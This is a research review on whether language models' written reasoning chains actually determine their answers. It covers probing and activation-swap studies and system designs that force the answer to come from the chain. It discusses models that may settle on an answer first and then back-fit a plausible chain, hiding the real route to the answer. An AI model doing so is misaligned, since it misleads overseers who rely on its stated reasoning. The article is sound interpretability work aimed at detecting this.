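The score of 17.9% for A is probably no better than chance. Five of the nine models scored exactly 17.8%, which is presumably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. In every model, the probe's accuracy for both values passed 90% only after the chain had started, generally a few tokens before the model wrote them down.

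Kudo and colleagues then swapped activations between two problems, one equation and four layers at a time, while holding the text of the chain fixed. Swaps in the later part of the chain often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, whereas swaps in the question had little effect. Swapping the activations at the written "B = 5" also changed the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", but swapping those at "B = 2 + 3" did not. The model therefore seems to have taken the 5 from its own chain instead of adding 2 and 3 again.

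These swaps revealed a dependence on the chain that a removal test would have missed. Without a chain, Qwen still got 77.8% of the problems right, so it often did not need one. But when it did write a chain, its answer depended on what it had written.

Kudo and colleagues only tentatively conclude that the chains are faithful. They deliberately left open whether the chain depends on something the model held beforehand, so the probes provide the study's only evidence against back-fitting. Swapping one equation of the question at a time could also miss information that the model stores in several places.

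#### Could both studies be right?

Both studies used Qwen 2.5 7B, one of them in an instruction-tuned version, so the choice of model can't account for the whole difference. The tasks are a more likely cause, because anyone who knows what an iPhone is can spot the anachronism at once, while A can't be found without first finding B. Kudo and colleagues make this argument, and point out that the earlier probes also performed poorly on Logical Deduction, the task most like theirs.

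The two sets of scores also measure different things. A model can have a high AUC long before it has finished working if it leans slightly towards "yes" on the right questions, whereas a probe for A must identify the correct digit.

The two conclusions could both be true. Cox and colleagues ask whether something present before the chain influences the chain and the answer, while Kudo and colleagues ask whether the answer depends on the chain once it exists. A model could fit its chain to an early answer and then use the chain to produce its final answer.

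### When a probe fails and when it succeeds

The claim that models have no answer before the chain rests largely on probes that failed to find one. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) shows that this evidence can be weak, because standard probes can miss information that is present in the activations. Merin made ten copies of a word problem that differed only in one digit, so any later difference in the activations had to come from that digit. A probe that compared the copies at the last token of the prompt identified the digit at least 79% of the time on average in each of four models. A standard probe, which uses one prompt at a time, identified it between 12% and 27% of the time, and training on about 45,000 questions raised the best score to only 52%.

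If the 2 and the 3 in B = 2 + 3 both leave traces at later tokens, a probe that predicts 5 may be combining those traces itself rather than reading a sum that the network computed. Merin therefore compares each probe with a *copy ceiling*, the accuracy that the same kind of probe reaches when it receives only separate codes for the digits. A score above the ceiling means the network has combined the digits somehow, though not necessarily by adding them.

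Merin applied these checks to Kudo and colleagues' problems in Qwen2.5-7B. Before the chain, a standard probe read B correctly 64% of the time, which might suggest that the model had already done the sum. In a shorter chain format that goes straight to "B = 5, A = 6", Merin swapped different parts of the activations at the end of B's equation:

| Part swapped | Pairs in which the written B changed to the other problem's value (%) |
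|---|---|
| The whole state | 96 |
| Only the part that encodes the digit at that token | 96 |
| Only the part that encodes B, with any overlap with that digit removed | 2 |

The model was evidently taking an ingredient of the sum from that token, and there was little sign that it took the sum.

Merin also tested Qwen on problems that it answered correctly with no chain. For pairs with the same answer but different values of B, Merin swapped the activations in every layer at all five tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer. If the model had been carrying B across those tokens, the swap should have produced a new answer. It did so in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when Merin swapped the digit that differed between the two questions. This supports Kudo and colleagues on the intermediate value. In pairs with different answers, the same swap gave the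 other problem's answer about 8% of the time, so the model may sometimes carry a weak early form of the answer, or information it uses to compute one. Merin concludes that the tests cannot show whether the model, when it writes a chain, holds B beforehand.

These checks come from a preprint by a single author, Merin, who had to replace one of them after it failed to detect a value the model was about to write. The results on whether the model uses B come from only one model, tested on very simple sums.

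In Merin's clearest example of readable information that a model doesn't use, the prompt asks for the capital of the country where a given city lies, and the model never writes the country's name. At the last token, a probe (a simple classifier) could identify the country at least 92% of the time from the twelfth layer onwards. Yet replacing the whole state there with one from a prompt about a city in another country had no effect on the answer, in any layer tested up to the twentieth. The same kind of swap at the city's name changed the answer to the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases. A probe would do equally well at either token, so a swap is needed to find out which one affects the answer. Likewise, when a probe can read an answer just before a reasoning chain, a swap is needed to test whether the model uses that information.

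### What the answer token reads

A more direct approach is to trace where the answer gets its information. Transformers bring information forward from earlier tokens through *attention*, which weights each of those tokens. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) divides the text into segments, such as the question and the reasoning, and measures how much of the answer tokens' attention goes to each. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) applies a similar method to school mathematics problems. In correct solutions, attention moves from earlier to later parts of the chain as the model writes its answer, and keeps returning to key steps such as plans and conclusions.

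A model that relied on its chain might well show this pattern, but so could one that had already computed the final number and was restating its working in order. Attention weights also don't show what information the model took from a token, or whether the answer would have changed without it.

In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) copied activations from a run with a reasoning chain into a run where the model answered the same question directly. The copied activations contained information that could lead the second run to the right answer, and those from early in the chain were especially useful. Activations at verbs and names led to correct reasoning more often than those at numbers and symbols. But activations at a chain token also draw on the question, so the useful information may not be anything the chain's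 text states. The experiment also doesn't show that the original run used this information to reach its own answer, because it tested the effect on the second run.

A model that reads from the question when it answers may still be using its chain. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examines models that do their intermediate steps in activations instead of words, on synthetic tasks with several stages. The models build up an intermediate result over these hidden steps, then combine it at the answer position with the last input, which arrives there almost directly from the question. A written chain could work the same way whenever the deterministic map needs something from the question, as when a query has to run on a table.

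#### Circuits behind individual steps

The most detailed study of this kind, *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026), traces single steps of a chain. The researchers replaced parts of Llama 3.1 8B with *transcoders*, components that imitate the originals using a small number of more interpretable features. For each step, they drew a graph of which tokens and features influenced the output. They trained a classifier to recognise incorrect steps from properties of the graph, such as its density and the strength of its most active features.

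On synthetic arithmetic, this classifier reached an AUC of 0.92, compared with 0.76 for the best competing method. It scored 0.76 on true-or-false logic and 0.70 on school mathematics. The signs of error differed between tasks, and a classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.57 on school mathematics.

The graphs also helped the researchers correct one of the model's mistakes. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied by 7 before adding the second 7, writing 7 × 14 = 98 and finishing with 105. The graph showed an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers switched that feature off, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

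This is good evidence about why the step went wrong, but the classifier predicts whether the chain is correct, not whether the answer came from it. The corrected example doesn't show whether the model used the chain either, because the repaired chain and the question both lead to 147. Zhao and colleagues also ran their analysis on the modified model, whose substitute parts only approximate the original.

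### Two internal accounts of the same measurement

Sometimes a measurement inside the model fits two explanations, just as the written chain did. Merin gave Ouro-1.4B, a model that runs its layers several times, problems like this one: Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13, so how many are left? Just before the model wrote the last digit of the answer, its activations contained a faint signal for the sum 30 + 30, which the model never writes.

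The model may have added the first two numbers to get 60 and then subtracted 13, but it could also have reached 47 some other way. Anyone can recover 60 from a state that holds both 47 and 13 by adding them. Merin measured last digits, and the sum of the first two numbers always has the same last digit as the answer plus the third number. No probe for the sum can tell the two apart, however accurate it is. Model C's arithmetic raised the same difficulty, because adding 19 to the answer always gives the middle number.

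Merin tried to separate the two accounts by changing the part of the activations that encodes the sum. This altered the answer in about 4% of pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random change, an effect too small to decide between the accounts. Merin also looked for the sum before the model had read the third number, when it could not yet have an answer to work back from. Merin found no clear running total there, and replacing the whole state at that point left the answer unchanged.

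## Systems in which the answer can only come from the chain

A designer can rule out a direct route from question to answer by giving the question to one component, which writes the chain, and only the chain to a second, which produces the answer. Researchers then don't need to test for such a route. In the arithmetic example, the second component would receive 18 − 19 but not 2 × 9 − 19, so it could get the answer (−1, which is 96 modulo 97) only by doing the subtraction.

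### FaiRR: choosing premises and drawing conclusions separately

ProofWriter's iterative model has the whole theory in view when it writes a conclusion, so it may use sentences that it doesn't cite. Sanyal and colleagues designed FaiRR to prevent this. It divides each step among three transformers, which they trained separately:

1. The *rule selector* receives the statement to be proved, all the facts and all the rules. It picks one rule or decides to stop.
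2. The *fact selector* receives the statement, the chosen rule and all the facts. It picks the facts to use with that rule.
3. The *knowledge composer* receives only the chosen rule and facts. It writes a conclusion, which joins the facts for the next round.

When the rule selector stops, a program looks for the statement or its negation, as in ProofWriter, and returns "unknown" if it finds neither.

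FaiRR's composer can draw a wrong conclusion from the sentences it receives. Given the rule that blue people are quiet and the fact that Chris is blue, it could write "Dave is quiet". An unselected sentence about Steve could not have caused that mistake, because the composer never received it. Sanyal and colleagues examined 50 of FaiRR's errors by hand and found that 20% were wrong conclusions from the selected sentences. In the other 80%, the rule selector had stopped too early.

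These early stops show that FaiRR can give one answer, "unknown", without a chain. The rule selector has both the statement and the theory, so it could judge a statement unprovable and stop at once, and the program would then return "unknown".

FaiRR's selectors also receive the statement being tested and can use it to choose steps, whereas ProofWriter's iterative model never receives the question. Sanyal and colleagues gave the selectors the statement for efficiency. Nearly everything FaiRR derives is relevant to the statement, and it runs about 3.5 times faster than ProofWriter. The design therefore prevents hidden premises within a step, but the selectors could still choose steps that lead to a particular answer.

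### Selection-Inference: a language model that never receives the question

Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, made a similar division using pretrained language models guided by five worked examples. A selection model receives the question and the context and picks sentences for one step. An inference model then writes a new fact from those sentences and its worked examples, without receiving the question or the earlier steps. After a fixed number of steps, the last new fact becomes the answer. Creswell and colleagues say that the model therefore "cannot bypass the selection to compute its answer".

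This depends on what the selection model is allowed to write. When Creswell and colleagues let it write freely, it often made up facts. Such a model could work out the answer itself and present it as a "fact" for the inference model to repeat. They therefore used the model to score how likely each sentence in the context was and took the most likely one, so it could only select existing sentences. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) keeps this restriction.

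A model that can only copy can still select what to copy. Creswell and colleagues consider a question about the colour of a lion called Greg, with a white lion and a green lion in the context. If the selection model picks the white lion, the inference model concludes that lions are white and then that Greg is white. If the selection model picks the green lion, the inference model concludes that Greg is green. They point out that a reader can see which lion the system relied on. This is a real advantage, but it doesn't show whether the selection model picked the green lion because it had already reached the answer "green".

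The inference model may also draw on what it learned in pretraining. Creswell and colleagues suspect that their largest model may rely on familiar claims, such as that sheep are afraid of wolves, even when the context contradicts them. Withholding the question does not stop a language model from adding such knowledge to the sentences it receives.

### Faithful Chain-of-Thought: a solver runs the chain

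An ordinary program has no such knowledge to add. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a language model translate each question into a mixture of English comments and code, which a solver then ran. In one CLUTRR story, Gabrielle drives her daughter Dorothy to the hospital, and Dorothy's son Vincent arrives later. The question is how Vincent is related to Gabrielle. Without its comments, the chain is:

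- relation(Vincent, Dorothy) = son
- relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle) = daughter
- relation(Vincent, Gabrielle) = relation(Vincent, Dorothy) @ relation(Dorothy, Gabrielle)

The solver applies the rule son @ daughter = grandson and returns "grandson". It uses only the code and its list of family rules, not the story or the comments. The solver is the deterministic map from code to answer, so the answer always agrees with the code by design, and any valid edit to the code changes the answer exactly as the map requires.

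The guarantee covers only the code. In their main experiments, Lyu and colleagues did not require the comments to match the code, so Dorothy could be a daughter in a comment and a sister in the line of code below it. They also say that they do not claim the translation step is interpretable.

*Logic-LM* (2023) presents a similar system and describes its reasoning as guaranteed to be faithful as long as the translation is correct. This conflates the translation's correctness with the reasoning's faithfulness. The solver's answer comes from the translation even when the translation is wrong, and the model may have chosen even a correct translation because of the answer it leads to.

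### Giving a program the edited chain

Somov and colleagues added a tool of this kind to their edit test. In this version, they prompt the model to fill in the rubric and pass it to a scoring program without working out the grade itself. After an edit, the model must continue from the words "Final tool call:" with a list of true and false values. The program's output counts as the answer. On TabFact the model passes its query, and on CRUXEval it passes its trace. For both, the program also needs part of the question, such as the table.

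With the tool, the gap between agreement before the edit and agreement both before and after it fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and dataset. The largest remaining gaps were on RiceChem, at 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B. Somov and colleagues think these small models had trouble writing the tool call correctly.

The model still has the question when it writes the tool call, so it could pass a list that differs from its rubric. The scoring would miss some of these differences because it compares only the grades, not the lists. If a rubric has six true items out of eight, 27 other lists also give a grade of 6. A program that read the rubric directly from the text would avoid this problem.

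#### Why the gaps without the tool differ

The tool comparison, which covers eight models and three datasets, gives a gap of 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B on AVeriTeC without the tool. The study's separate results for twelve models imply a gap of 0.41. For AVeriTeC, the table shows agreement before the edit, agreement both before and after it, and the gap between the two.

| Model | Eight-model results | Twelve-model results |
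|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 0.83, 0.21, gap 0.62 | 0.77, 0.60, gap 0.17 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.93, 0.29, gap 0.64 | 0.72, 0.31, gap 0.41 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.86, 0.46, gap 0.40 | 0.87, 0.76, gap 0.11 |

The 0.62 given for the smallest Qwen model in the tool comparison also matches the eight-model results. The discussion of prompts mixes the two sets of results as well. In the text, Falcon-3 7B improves from 0.46 to 0.62 under stronger instructions, but in the accompanying table it falls from 0.76 to 0.70. The RiceChem results barely differ between the two sets, so the researchers probably changed how they prompted or scored the other datasets. If the gaps with the tool remain near zero, the tool still helps on AVeriTeC, but much less than the comparison suggests.

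The mismatch also casts doubt on the earlier finding that agreement rose from 0.72 to 0.93 after preference training. The figures of 0.93 and 0.29 for untrained Qwen-3 8B are the same as those the study reports for the trained model, so the rise may come from a difference between the two rounds of evaluation and not from training.

#### Difficulty or bypass?

Somov and colleagues conclude that most of the gap came from difficulty applying the map. But they also describe models as reluctant to revise a verdict on AVeriTeC, and suggest that strong code models bypass the trace on CRUXEval. The recovery with the tool fits both explanations.

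Suppose an edit reduces the number of true items in a rubric from seven to six. One model miscounts them and answers 5. Another ignores the rubric and answers 7. If both models instead copy the rubric into a tool call, the program returns 6 for both, because it counts the items and sets the grade.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) gives some independent support for difficulty as an explanation. Models wrote formal plans for mathematics and logic problems, and a solver carried out the plans much better on average than a model did. But adding up eight rubric items is easier than carrying out many of those plans, and difficulty is a poor explanation for the CRUXEval results. Qwen3-235B followed edited traces less often than any of the smaller models, but it was the best at working out what unedited functions return, so it is unlikely to be the worst at a step like doubling 7.

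If models relied on their chains but made mistakes applying the map, a program that applied the map perfectly should usually raise accuracy. The table shows average accuracy in the three conditions. The no-chain averages exclude Qwen3-235B.

| Dataset | No chain | Model answers after its chain | Program answers from the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
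| TabFact | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| CRUXEval | not reported | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Accuracy fell on three of the four datasets. On CRUXEval, where lucky guesses are rare, Qwen3-235B's accuracy fell from 0.71 to 0.58. This suggests that some of its correct answers had not come from its traces. But badly formatted tool calls would also lower accuracy, and on TabFact a model can guess "true" or "false" when its query would not run. At least for rubrics, showing the model the edited chain without the student's answer is a cleaner test.

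### A chain picked for its result

Even a solver that receives nothing but the chain can return an answer that the model chose in advance. Write q for the question, c for the chain and f for the deterministic map. The solver guarantees that the answer is f(c), however the model arrived at c. Suppose the model first settles on an answer h(q) by some other route and then picks any chain for which

f(c) = h(q).

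The solver will return h(q). The answer depends entirely on the chain, but the model picked the chain to produce that answer.

In Vincent's case, suppose the model selects "grandson" because it associates that answer with stories of this kind, and then searches for two relations that lead to it. The table shows some of the chains it could write.

| Vincent is Dorothy's | Dorothy is Gabrielle's | Solver returns | Fits the story |
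|---|---|---|---|
| son | daughter | grandson | yes |
| brother | granddaughter | grandson | no |
| son | sister | nephew | no |

If the model writes the second chain, the solver returns the right answer from two false relations. The chain would still pass an edit test, because changing "granddaughter" to "daughter" gives brother @ daughter, for which the solver correctly returns "son". Only a check against the story would catch the false relations. If the model also consults the story when choosing among chains that lead to "grandson", it will write the first chain, as an honest translator would.

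The third chain shows why this matters when looking for the cause of an error. The solver returns "nephew", and the chain suggests that the model misread Dorothy as Gabrielle's sister. It may have done so, or it may have settled on "nephew" first and then written "sister" so that the solver would return that answer. In the second case, teaching the model to read the story more carefully might not help.

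Some chains contain information that the question does not supply. In another of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the question is whether an apple would sink in water. The language model supplies densities of 0.75 for the apple and 1 for water, and the solver compares them. If the model had already computed the answer "no", it could have written any density below 1 for the apple, and the solver would still have returned "no". A model could also write code that just states its answer, and the solver would run it.

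### What could expose a back-fitted chain

Checking each relation against the story catches false relations. To catch a model that fits its chain only to the answer, researchers could use pairs of stories with the same answer but different chains. In a second story with the answer "grandson", Vincent might be Dorothy's brother and Dorothy Gabrielle's granddaughter. If the model still wrote "son" and "daughter", it would be fitting a familiar chain to the answer. A model that used the story to choose the relations would pass.

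Another test is to suggest a wrong answer without changing the facts, for example by adding "I think Vincent is her nephew" to the prompt. If the model then changes "daughter" to "sister" in its chain, the suggested answer has influenced the translation. If the chain stays the same, the test shows only that this suggestion had no effect. Researchers with access to the model's activations could also change an answer it seems to hold before it starts translating.

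Designers could also prevent back-fitting by withholding the query. A model could translate every sentence of a CLUTRR story into a relation before it receives the query, which names two characters. It couldn't then fit the translation to the query, though it might predict the query from the story. ProofWriter's iterative model already works this way. The method doesn't suit rubrics, because the query is always for a grade and so can't be withheld. Designers could instead have a separate run of the model mark each rubric item without access to the other marks. No single run could then control the total, though an overall impression of the student might still influence every mark.

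### Costs in accuracy and scope

These designs don't always reduce accuracy. With Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, Lyu and colleagues' system did better than ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on nine of ten datasets. The largest relative gain, 21.4%, was on CLUTRR. On ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model got 58.75% of answers right with Selection-Inference and 41.32% with ordinary chains. FaiRR did slightly worse than ProofWriter on familiar problems but much better when the names were new. The table gives percentages of correct answers and proofs after training on questions up to depth 3.

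| Test | ProofWriter, iterative | FaiRR |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar names, all depths | 99.8, 99.7 | 99.2, 98.8 |
| Familiar names, depth 3 | 99.7, 99.1 | 96.6, 95.3 |
| New names, all depths | 89.6, 88.4 | 96.8, 95.9 |
| New names, depth 3 | 72.7, 67.8 | 89.8, 85.7 |

Sanyal and colleagues think that limiting each component's input left FaiRR fewer accidental patterns to exploit.

Whether a forced chain helps probably depends on which part of the task is hard. On CLUTRR, the individual relations are often easy to find in the story but hard to combine over many steps, so a solver does the hard part. On AVeriTeC, the models did far better without a checklist. The hard part there is judging the evidence, and a few yes-or-no answers may leave out much of what a model would use to reach its verdict.

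When Creswell and colleagues trained their two models on ProofWriter's data, the inference model soon got more than 99% of single steps right. The selection model did worse, especially on problems that needed many steps, because choosing an early step requires planning ahead. The selection model therefore had the harder part of the reasoning, and it is also the component that receives the question and that the design constrains least.

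The designs also limit which questions a system can handle. Selection-Inference assumes that the context contains everything needed and that the question has a definite answer. A solver needs the problem translated into formal language, but *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) notes that the language model may translate it incorrectly, or the problem may not have a unique answer. Its system relaxes the strict logic and has the language model and solver work together to find where the chain breaks. This lets the system handle more questions, but also gives the language model another way to influence the answer.
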